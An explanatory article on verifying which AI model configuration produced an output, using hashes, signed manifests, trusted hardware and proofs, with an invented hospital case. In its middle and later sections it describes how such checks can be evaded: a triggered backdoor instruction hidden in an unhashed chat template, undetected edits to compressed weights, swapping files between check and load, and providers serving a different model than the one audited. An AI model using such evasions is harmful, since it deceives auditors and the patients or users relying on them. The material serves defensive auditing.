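# Proving which configuration an AI model ran: what a local measurement shows, and when trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs are needed

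## The claim to be checked and who is checking it

Organisations that run AI language models make claims about them to people who cannot inspect them, such as that a service uses a particular model, that an auditor tested this exact version, or that nobody has changed its instructions since. They can back these claims with methods ranging from publishing a short code computed from the model's files to using special processors and cryptographic proofs. A model's public name is weak evidence, because the company can change nearly everything in the service and keep the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier therefore could not know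 whether their findings still applied.

### An invented case: the hospital's discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model of about 32 billion parameters to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and what to do next. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces, and "open-weight" means the developer has published them, so the hospital can run the model on its own servers. The service starts on 2 March. On 19 March a summary tells the family doctor to continue a blood thinner that the ward had stopped. A physician signs it, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. In May an investigator asks which model, prompt and settings produced that summary. The hospital provides a document dated 2 March that lists the approved files and a code computed from them.

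The hospital is the *operator*, which runs the model and makes the claim about it. The investigator is the *verifier*, who must decide whether to believe the claim. In other cases the verifier is a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

Real hospitals are close to doing this. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models for writing discharge notes at a Swiss hospital, using two graphics processors (GPUs) inside the hospital's own secure network (*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*).

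### What a configuration consists of

The *configuration* is everything that determines how a deployed model answers. Any item in this table can change while the hospital keeps using the same model name.

| Part | What it does | A change that keeps the name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The hospital installs a newer release |
| Number format | Sets how many bits store each weight | A 4-bit copy replaces the 16-bit one to save memory |
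| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights for a special task | An adapter for cardiology loads for every ward |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes | An update splits drug names differently |
| Chat template | Wraps instructions and requests in the markers the model expects | The marker between instructions and patient notes goes missing |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before every request | Someone deletes the line about stopped drugs |
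| Sampling settings | Govern how the software picks each next token | An administrator raises the randomness |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and processes requests | An update groups requests in larger batches |
| Filters and tools | Block text, or fetch data such as laboratory results | A filter rejects notes that describe an assault |

Ristea and Mavroudis also count hardware and request routing as part of the configuration, with good reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that GPU type, the number of GPUs and batch size can each change a model's output even when the software always picks the most likely token.

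The hospital studies suggest that the prompt and content filter, which people tend to treat as details, matter as well as the weights. Burn and colleagues had nine physicians score summaries on a scale from 9 to 45. The same model, Mixtral 8x7B, earned a median of 28 with instructions alone, 32 with four sample summaries added to the prompt, and 33 after further training on the hospital's past notes. Changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as changing the weights, though the physicians agreed poorly and the final one-point difference may mean nothing. At a London hospital trust, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, kept GPT-4 fixed and rewrote the prompt. Physicians refused to sign 20 of 43 summaries before the revision and 7 of 39 after it. Some of that fall has other causes,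 since the team also dropped certain input notes and added the answer "yes, with minor changes". The team also had to replace the default content filter, which was blocking prompts whose language it classed as violent.

Number format mainly affects memory use. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take about 64 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take about 16. The loss in quality varies a great deal. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compressed five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on three multiple-choice medical tests. At 4 bits, one model lost 19.7% on one of those tests, and another lost nothing on any of them. A third, Qwen2.5-7B, kept nearly all its accuracy but refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests. Larger models seem to lose less. *Medmarks* (2026) reports a small but consistent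 loss at 4 bits for a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, close in size to the hospital's.

Those are averages over many questions, but the investigator has only one summary. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same small models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which divide their bits differently between range and precision. Although the software always chose the most likely token, the two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. When the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from different text. The answer is often the same even when the text differs. In one coding test, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text for only 26.2% of problems but the same pass-or-fail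 result for 97.6%. In a mathematics test, however, switching formats changed whether the answer was correct for 19% of that model's prompts.

Sampling settings control how the next token is chosen from the probabilities the model assigns. *Temperature* makes the choice more or less random, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. *Top-p* restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90% (*LLMs in Qualitative Research*, 2026). The effect on average quality seems modest and is not always in the expected direction. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) compared 84 healthcare set-ups at temperatures 0 and 0.5. Scores fell in 52 and rose in 23, with a median change of −0.02, but each setting was run only once and no difference was statistically significant. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate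 in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that temperature zero can increase invented content for most models, and that the choice of model mattered more than the temperature. The weights therefore usually matter more than the sampling settings for overall quality, but the two matter equally for the summary of 19 March, because at a temperature above zero the same request can yield one draft that continues the blood thinner and another that stops it.

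The investigator also cannot determine the configuration from the text. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the model assigns the next token w a probability P(w), and someone wants the service to show a different probability Q(w). Serving software that multiplies each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w) produces exactly Q(w), as long as P(w) is above zero wherever Q(w) is. Retrained weights could produce the same Q(w) without that software, and nobody who sees only the outputs could tell which method was used, so the investigator needs some other kind of record. Camargo offers no evidence that any large provider uses serving software to change probabilities in this way.

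### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Such records use three cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, which can be written in 64 characters. Changing one byte of a 64-gigabyte weight file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An investigator who has the approved digest and a copy of the weights can therefore check that they match without trusting whoever supplied the copy. This check does not establish whether anyone ever loaded that file into the server.

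A signer computes a *digital signature* on data with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that data. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a scheme for signed records of what an AI agent keeps in memory, assumes that nobody can break the hash function or forge signatures, and that the verifier obtained the genuine public key by a separate route. Otherwise, an attacker who replaces both the records and the published keys can present a false history that passes every check. Even with the genuine key, Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, the signature on an AI agent's log proves only that a key held by the running software produced the record, not what that software was.

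A genuine signed statement can also be out of date. To rule that out, the verifier chooses a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, and requires the signed answer to include it. A statement from 2 March cannot contain a number that the investigator picked in May. Sokolov tested this on an emulated security chip, and the check rejected an old statement presented under a new nonce. However, a nonce sent in May yields evidence only about May. To help in the blood thinner case, a nonce would have had to be sent with the request on 19 March.

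### Three claims that come apart

"We run the approved model" bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

The *starting-state claim* is that the approved configuration was present when the service started on 2 March. The *unchanged-state claim* is that it stayed the same from then until the response came out on 19 March. The *response-link claim* is that this configuration produced this summary from this patient's notes.

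Suppose that on 11 March, after complaints about long letters, an administrator uses a settings page to shorten the system prompt and removes the line about stopped drugs. The server does not restart. The starting-state claim is still true and the 2 March document is still accurate, but the unchanged-state claim is false.

Now suppose that nobody touches the server, but on 19 March it is overloaded and the network passes the request to a backup machine that holds a 4-bit copy of the model. The approved configuration is still on the server, unchanged since 2 March, but it did not write the summary. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) similarly cautions that, for its own archived experiments, a digest kept on file does not automatically identify the model that ran at the time. The mismatch can also be deliberate. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection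 in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that answers the verifier's test questions with the advertised model but serves its users a different one.

The investigator wants to establish the response link. Direct proof of it would settle the question even without any records from the preceding weeks. The hospital's document supports only the starting-state claim, and only if the investigator trusts the software that computed the digest.

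### Mistakes, intruders and deceit

How far that trust should go depends on what might have gone wrong.

An honest operator can make mistakes, and routine maintenance also changes services. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as normal. They sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months, making 69,600 requests, and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the system behind each answer. The steadiest name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different codes, and the least steady returned 223. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so the counts show that it cannot serve as a stable reference, but not that the answers changed. The hospital's own digests offer good protection against forgetfulness and routine updates, provided that software takes them automatically and often. In these cases nobody is tampering with the measuring program, so the digest on 12 March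 would have differed from the one on 2 March and exposed the edited prompt.

An outsider who has broken into the machine can alter the measuring program along with the model, so that it keeps reporting the old digest. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a test in which a modified program kept its old self-reported identity. The processor's own measurement, which the program could not alter, did not match the approved one, so the system withheld its decryption keys and the users' data. This was a single tampered start in a small experiment, but it shows that the evidence has to come from something the intruder cannot rewrite. In this case, the hospital wants the truth as much as the investigator does. A disloyal employee with administrator rights poses much the same problem, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists malicious staff among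 the threats to hosted models.

The hardest case is an operator with a motive to deceive. For a company that sells access to a model, the motive is usually money. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme, assumes a provider that swaps in a cheaper model or computes in 8-bit numbers after advertising 16-bit ones. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds skipped layers, shortened context, a cheaper system prompt and cached answers to similar earlier requests. The hospital's motive would be to avoid liability. It owns the server, the measuring program and the signing key, so after the bleed it could write and sign any record that suited it. As Song observes, a signed record is then a statement by the party whose cheating the verifier wants to detect. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed records of model requests and responses, acknowledges that its signatures prove only that a malicious signer signed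 the record.

Sokolov compares such a log to an aircraft crew's own logbook, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The logbook may be entirely accurate, but a verifier who suspects the crew still needs the recorder.

### Three kinds of evidence, and what none of them covers

A *local measurement* is a digest of the configuration, computed by software that the operator controls. It takes few resources to produce, and it is only as reliable as that software and the people who run it.

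A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host's software cannot read or change. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which this statement covers the weights, prompt template and settings as well as the code.

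A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* is a cryptographic proof that a model the operator fixed in advance produced a given output from a given input, without revealing anything else about the model. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator or a chip maker, but computing the proof takes far more work than computing the answer.

All three concern identity, and none shows that the model is safe or its answer correct. Ristea and Mavroudis split a statement such as "this system passed its safety test" into two parts: some configuration passed, and the system now in use is that configuration. Technical evidence of identity can support the second part, but it doesn't show whether the test was any good. Camargo makes the same point about attestation, which can establish that a particular policy ran but not that it was fair or lawful.

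A correctly identified system can make errors even when nobody has tampered with it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a study at a Dutch academic hospital in which clinicians compared 292 summaries from a tool built into the patient records with 292 written by physicians. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the tool's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians', and nine of the tool's were classified as rejected. If the approved configuration wrote the line about the blood thinner, the investigator next questions the people who tested and approved it and the physician who signed. If another configuration wrote it, the investigator first questions whoever changed the system or let the request reach the wrong machine.

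## Taking a local measurement and what it leaves out

Computing a digest takes one command, and most of the work in a local measurement is deciding what to hash, because staff describe a configuration with names such as "the 32B model" or "the discharge prompt", while a hash function needs exact files and values. Before the service opens on 2 March, the hospital lists the parts, finds the file or value behind each name, writes the settings in a standard form, hashes every part, combines the hashes into one, and gets an outsider to date the combined hash.

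### From names to files and values

The hospital's list might have twelve fields.

| | Field | How staff describe it | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | "The 32B model, latest release" | Digests of all the weight files, about 64 gigabytes |
| 2 | Number format | "16-bit" | BF16 |
| 3 | Adapters | (blank) | "None" |
| 4 | Tokenizer | "Comes with the model" | Digests of the tokenizer files |
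| 5 | Chat template | "Comes with the model" | Digest of the template the server loads |
| 6 | System prompt | "Discharge prompt, version 3" | Digest of the full text |
| 7 | Sampling settings | "Temperature 0.2" | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9 |
| 8 | Length limit | (blank) | 2,048 tokens |
| 9 | Serving software | "Current version" | Digest of the installed package, and its start-up options |
| 10 | Hardware | "The GPU server" | Type and number of GPUs, driver version |
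| 11 | Content filter | "The vendor's filter" | Vendor, reported version, "contents not measured" |
| 12 | Laboratory tool | "Lab lookup" | Digests of its code and of the description the model reads |

"Latest release" is a mutable name, which can point to different files on different days. In its usual set-up, KServe, which is widely used software for running models on clusters of servers, downloads the weights from such an address at startup without checking them against anything, according to Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Kliukovkin, who wrote part of KServe's delivery code, proposes that KServe compare the files with an expected digest and refuse to start if they differ. For 140 gigabytes of data, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53% because the machine had to read everything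 from disk again. Model names at hosted services have the same problem. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) could not show from its records which version most of its model names had referred to.

The blanks in the table are just as risky, because the software fills them with defaults. In the experiments of *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), the program sent its requests without a temperature, top-p or random seed, so the provider's defaults applied. A record copied from those requests would omit the temperature the provider used. The hospital can look up the defaults on its own server. An operator that cannot find a value should record it as unknown. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing commercial AI systems, marks such settings "def." and warns readers not to infer a number from the mark.

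### One canonical form, one digest

The same settings can be written as text in many ways, and each version has a different hash digest. A *canonical form* is a fixed rule for writing them, for example with names in alphabetical order, no optional spaces and one way of writing each number. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies such a rule before hashing, so that field order and spacing cannot affect the digest. The next table shows the effect on field 7, written in JSON, a common text format for settings. The four-character digests are invented examples.

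| Settings as stored | Digest of the stored text | Digest after canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| `{"temperature":0.2,"top_p":0.9}` | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| `{"top_p":0.9,"temperature":0.2}` | c41e | 3f9a |
| `{"temperature":0.7,"top_p":0.9}` | 8b07 | 8b07 |

Without the rule, swapping two names would raise the same alarm as a real change of temperature. With it, only the temperature matters.

The rule should sort names but keep lists in their original order, since the order of the sample summaries in a prompt can affect the answer. The order of names also matters if the serving software pastes a tool's JSON description straight into the prompt, because reordering them changes the text the model reads. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) covers both possibilities by storing two digests of every request, one of its canonical form and one of the exact bytes sent. The time of the measurement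 should be left out of the hash, as in *IBIB*, because otherwise two measurements of the same configuration would never match.

The hospital now has twelve digests. It can list them in a file, called a *manifest*, and sign it. It can also combine them in a *Merkle tree*. Software hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. Raising the temperature to 0.7 changes the digest of field 7, three digests above it, and the root. The other eleven field digests stay the same, so comparing the old and new lists shows which field changed.

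A tree also lets the hospital disclose one field and keep the rest private. To prove that the sampling settings belonged to the measured configuration, the hospital gives the investigator those settings and four neighbouring digests (128 bytes in total). The investigator can then recompute the root from these. Anyone could discover a short value, such as the temperature, by hashing every plausible setting and looking for a match, so the hospital should add a secret random string to each field before hashing. It should reuse that string in later measurements so that the digests remain comparable. If the hospital doesn't need partial disclosure, a signed list works just as well.

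The date has to come from outside the hospital, because its staff could write a document in May and date it 2 March. An independent timestamping service can sign the root together with the time it arrived, or the hospital can publish the root in a log that other people copy. Either method proves only that the root existed by 2 March.

Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gives a good published example of such a record for two small models running on an Apple computer. The record lists digests of the weight, tokenizer and configuration files, and separates the settings the experimenter requested from those known to have taken effect. For instance, Rykhtik requested a temperature of 0.6 for both models but had no confirmation that the serving software applied every sampling setting. Nobody had noted the version of that software, so Rykhtik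 left the entry unknown instead of filling in whatever version was installed later. Compiling the record also revealed that one model labeled "4-bit" kept 126 of its modules at 8 bits. Rykhtik acknowledges that local timestamps and digests cannot prove when the analysis plan was written.

### What signatures and inventories cover

Developers can do part of this work for the files they publish. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, in which one signature covers a list of the model's files and their digests. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to alter or repackage the model. The list can include tokenizers and configuration files as well as weights.

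NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source program that recomputes the digests. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* distinguishes this process from the checksum that the company's serving software computes automatically after a download. A checksum alone can reveal that a file is damaged, but it gives no evidence of who published the file.

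Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived secret keys because a key kept for years risks being stolen. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a signer proves an identity, such as a company's automated training job, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Anyone can still check the signature after the certificate expires, and a company that watches the log can notice an insider releasing a model in its name.

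A valid signature shows who signed a file, but not whether it is the file the operator meant to run. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could supply an older version with a genuine signature from the same signer, so the operator should also require a particular digest. Signatures also often cover only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only the weights or packaged programs, while people keep editing the unsigned templates and metadata. Its attack works through those unsigned files, and signing and checking the complete bundle would prevent it.

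A *bill of materials* lists the parts of a piece of software or a model. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) compares the main schemes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats, list what an artefact contains. SLSA, a security framework, adds records of the source code and build environment, and Sigstore records the signer. None of them identifies the site the operator got its copy from.

Like the hospital's own digests, these schemes authenticate files but don't show whether a server loaded them. The hospital could verify a signed model and then start the service from a different folder.

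### The 4-bit copy on the backup machine

A developer's signature on a model's weights does not cover a compressed copy. Suppose the developer signed the 16-bit weights, and the hospital downloaded the 4-bit copy for its backup machine from someone else. The compressed file has a different digest, and no calculation on the two digests can show that one file came from the other. The person who compressed the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that someone who had tampered with it could produce an equally valid signature. To check the file without trusting its maker, a verifier has to repeat the compression and check that the result is identical, byte for byte.

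Liu and Tsai measured how often published information makes that possible. They started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. GGUF is a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Two repositories contained no weight file, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they looked for the full-precision weights, the version of the compression software, and any calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters. They also looked for the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the compression software.

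None of the 198 recorded the build environment, so none met the standard. This partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for that information. The researchers also read the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write. Nineteen named the release of llama.cpp, the program that does the compressing, and one gave some of its build settings. A verifier could obtain the source weights and any calibration data in 148 cases, or in 111 if the full-precision file must be in the same repository. The result therefore shows that records are missing, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with these models.

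The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. All came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. Following the model cards alone reproduced just one of the eight. The cards omitted two settings:

- The recipe for each part of the model. The label on a 4-bit file suggests uniform treatment, but in three of the models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision.
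- Floating-point contraction, which is whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. Near a tie, the different rounding can change the scale factor for a block of weights, and with it the stored numbers.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files came out bit-for-bit identical on an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers. Five did on an ARM processor, and two of the three failures differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The one file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, which was built to suit the publisher's processor, and none of the six build configurations tried reproduced it. A verifier can read the recipe from the compressed file and guess at the environment, so the practical success rate across the 198 is above zero, and the trial establishes at least three successes among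 them.

Calibration data has to be published as a file because a description of how to make it isn't enough to reproduce it exactly. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's data from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, but compressing the model with the recomputed data changed 141 of its 335 tensors, the arrays that hold its weights. None of the signing or inventory standards they examined, including CycloneDX, requires this data or a usable description of the build environment.

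If a verifier accepts a near match, about two million small, randomly placed edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model could go unnoticed among the differences that honest builds produce. A targeted edit can have more effect with fewer changes. In one test, slightly altering the stored numbers for a single token made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests used detected the change. This method worked on two of three prompts. Checking a random sample of the file would not help much either. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 altered blocks among 27 million, a verifier would have to check about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

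They favour an exact match as the remedy. Turning contraction off made all four compression formats they tested identical on both types of processor. It raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, which they could not distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not turned contraction off by default. But an exact match starts from the full-precision weights, so it reproduces any fault already in them.

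A simpler option is for the hospital to compress the developer's signed weights itself and keep the recipe, calibration file, software release and build settings. In either case, it should hash the 4-bit file and record the backup machine as a separate configuration. The investigator could then at least confirm that the backup file in May is the one the hospital approved in March.

### What operators leave out

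A measurement reveals changes only in the parts it covers. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems whose manifests had six parts: the model and tokenizer, system prompt, tools, document retrieval, software dependencies, and output processing. The manifests left out the temperature and chat template. In a test of 120 tasks, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33% of the outputs, and adding an instruction to the chat template changed 78%, but all the digests still matched.

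They then hid an instruction in the chat template that took effect only when a trigger word appeared in the request. On ordinary tests, the altered system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 requests with the trigger, 86% of its outputs were harmful, and the digests again matched. A similar instruction in the system prompt did almost as much harm, but it changed the digest because the prompt was on the list.

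In the hospital, the usual omissions would show up weeks later as puzzles:

- The chat template. After an update the model starts ignoring some instructions, although the weights and system prompt match the approved ones.
- Server defaults. A new release of the serving software uses a different top-p, and repeated drafts of the same letter begin to vary more. The old and new records both have a blank in that field.
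- A remote filter. The vendor tightens its rules, and notes about assaults come back without a summary. Nothing on the hospital's own machines has changed.
- A retrieval index, the searchable store of documents that some systems add to a request. Someone loads an outdated guideline on blood thinners, and letters begin to repeat its advice.
- Tool definitions. The laboratory system starts to report a result in different units, and the model copies the number with the old ones.

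The hospital can hash a template, an index or a tool definition, but not a filter that runs on the vendor's computers. At best, it can record the version the vendor reports and send the filter a fixed set of test notes from time to time.

### Drift, incidents and releases

To catch accidental changes, the hospital can schedule a nightly job to repeat the measurement. At the disk speed in Kliukovkin's tests, about 125 megabytes a second, reading 64 gigabytes of weights takes roughly eight minutes. The job should read the prompt the server is using, not just the file it loaded at startup, or it could miss the edit of 11 March.

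Reading the summaries is a poor substitute for comparing digests. Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano, a language model, to judge outputs from systems in which they had altered one listed part. It accepted 94% of these outputs, compared with 99.7% of those from the unaltered system, because most of the altered systems' answers were still correct. Comparing digests caught every alteration, but the researchers computed the digests themselves, so the test didn't cover operators who lie about them.

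After an incident, stored digests can confirm that someone has reconstructed the right files. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) rebuilt its old prompts from recovered templates, and their digests matched the stored ones. But it had not archived the exact source code for every run, so it could not fully specify what had run. Nobody can recreate a lost file from its digest, so the hospital needs to keep the weights, templates, prompts and software packages along with the measurement.

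Even a complete archive may not reproduce the summary of 19 March word for word. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that exact replay may also require the random states, the contents of the cache and a record of which requests the server processed together. The hospital can still run the same notes through the archived configuration a few hundred times and count how many drafts continue the blood thinner. If none do, the investigator has good reason to suspect that a different configuration produced the letter.

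The digest also helps control releases. The people who approve a configuration sign its root, and the server refuses to start with any other. Kliukovkin argues that such a check must also block startup when the checking program crashes or the signature is missing, since an attacker could otherwise get past it by deleting the signature. The check can raise false alarms. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt and installed a minor software update, the digests changed but none of the system's decisions did. A person therefore has to review each mismatch and either approve the new digest or restore the old configuration. If the hospital records who approved each digest and why, the investigator can see in May that nobody had approved a prompt without the line about stopped drugs.

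## Changes after startup that the measurement does not show

A server that refuses to start with the wrong digest can still run an unapproved model, because checking the file and loading it are separate operations and the file can change between them. Much of the configuration can also change later without a change to any file.

### The gap between check and use

In a simple set-up, the hospital's server would start like this:

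1. The checking program opens the weight file by its path (its folder and name), reads all 64 gigabytes and computes the digest.
2. The digest matches the approved one, so the program closes the file and reports success.
3. The serving software receives the same path, opens the file again and loads what it finds there.

A path is a name, and the operating system looks up the file behind it each time a program opens it. If someone moves another file to that path after step 2, the server loads weights that nobody checked, while the log still records a match. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. An update job can also cause it by accident if it copies a new release into the folder at the wrong moment. Large models leave more time for such a change. The first read takes about eight minutes at an ordinary disk speed, and a change to a part that the program has already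 read will not affect the digest.

To ensure that the hash matches the model it loads, the server can read the file once, hash the bytes in memory and build the model from those same bytes. Alternatively, the operator can make the storage read-only so that separate reads for hashing and loading return the same bytes.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* tested both on Intel TDX, a technology that runs a whole virtual machine as a trusted execution environment. The service combined a small public model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private adapter trained to extract hotel and restaurant bookings from conversations. The researchers deliberately replaced the public model's weights, not the adapter, at different moments:

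- When they replaced the file before the check, the server refused to load it in all 24 trials.
- When they replaced it after the check, all 180 outputs changed if the server loaded the model by path. If it used the bytes it had already checked, all 180 outputs stayed the same.
- With read-only storage, the two loading methods gave identical outputs in all 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts by the service's own user account to write to the files failed.

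The experiment shows that the gap exists and that either remedy closes it, but not how often anyone exploits it. The median loading time was 6.2 seconds from the checked bytes and 5.6 seconds by path, a difference within the variation between runs. However, the model files totaled only about 400 megabytes. A server with a much larger model could hash each piece while copying it to the GPU and refuse requests until the complete digest matches.

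How well read-only storage protects files depends on who can turn the protection off. On an ordinary server, an administrator can make the storage writable again. In the study, the read-only files were part of the system image that the hardware measured at startup, so a different image would have produced a different measurement.

### Ordinary ways to change a running service

Closing this gap secures the starting-state claim for the weights. It doesn't secure the unchanged-state claim, because operators routinely change services while they run. Checking the original files again can miss all of these changes:

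| Change | What happens | Why the old files still match |
|---|---|---|
| Live prompt edit | A settings page stores new instructions in a database or in memory | The original prompt file is still on disk |
| Adapter swap | The server switches to another adapter or changes its strength | Neither adapter file has changed |
| Feature flag | A remote switch sends some requests to a different prompt or model | The program already contained both options |
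| Filter or index update | A vendor changes its rules, or staff add documents | The changed part is on another machine |
| Altered memory | An administrator's program or a memory-corruption bug changes loaded values | The change never reaches the disk |

An adapter can stop working even when the correct file is loaded. Its weights form two small matrices, A and B, for each part of the model that it adjusts. If h is the input to that part and W holds the original weights, the output is

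Wh + λB(Ah)

where λ sets the adapter's strength. With λ at zero, the second term disappears and only the original model remains. The TDX study compared λ = 2 with λ = 0 on 48 requests, repeated three times. All 144 pairs of outputs differed, and the zero setting gave exactly the same answers as running without the adapter. A digest of the adapter file would have been correct throughout. The measurement therefore has to include the strength setting and which adapter is active, and the operator has to control who can change them.

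*Feature flags* are switches that let developers turn on a new function without reinstalling the software, often for a small share of users first. Suppose a flag sends a random 5% of requests to a new prompt. If an investigator sends 20 test requests, there is a 36% chance that none of them reaches the new prompt (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the flag applies only to one ward, test requests from elsewhere will never reach it. The hospital needs a record of the flag's value for the request that produced the 19 March summary.

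### The changes to Grok's prompt

A change to a live chatbot's prompt caused a public incident in May 2025. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On 14 May it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one request was about a baseball player's salary and that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

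xAI posted an explanation the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It was not the first such case. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls.

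These explanations are xAI's own accounts of its systems. The company promised additional checks and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The collection covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

xAI's published system prompts did not give outsiders a complete record. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI again blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The broadcaster KEYT reports that the company said the change had been active for 16 hours. One of the sentences xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The developer Simon Willison looked for it in the history of the published prompts and did not find it.

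If xAI's accounts are right, a digest of the model's weights would have matched throughout both incidents. A digest of the published prompt would not have revealed the July problem either. A useful measurement would have had to cover the complete text that reached the model, including anything other software added.

### Measuring again at intervals

The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurement while the service runs. Suppose an honest program checks the live configuration every T minutes, and an unauthorised change lasts d minutes before someone reverses it. If the change begins at a random time, the chance that at least one check falls within it is

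P = min(1, d/T)

For example, with checks every ten minutes, a two-minute change is caught only if it begins in the two minutes before a check, which make up 20% of the interval. The next table applies the formula to changes of different lengths, using three hours for the "few hours" of the May incident.

| The change lasts | Check every minute | Check every 10 minutes | Check every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
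| 10 seconds | 17% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 20% | 0.14% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 16 hours | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 8 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A nightly check of the live prompt would have caught the hospital's eight-day edit, but it would almost certainly miss a two-minute change.

Frequent checks are practical for prompts and settings, which a computer can hash in a fraction of a second, but much harder for the weights. If each read from disk takes over eight minutes, a check every ten minutes would keep the disk busy most of the time and would still cover only the stored file. To check the loaded weights, the program has to read them from GPU memory, where the serving software may have rearranged or converted them, in which case the operator also needs an approved digest for that form.

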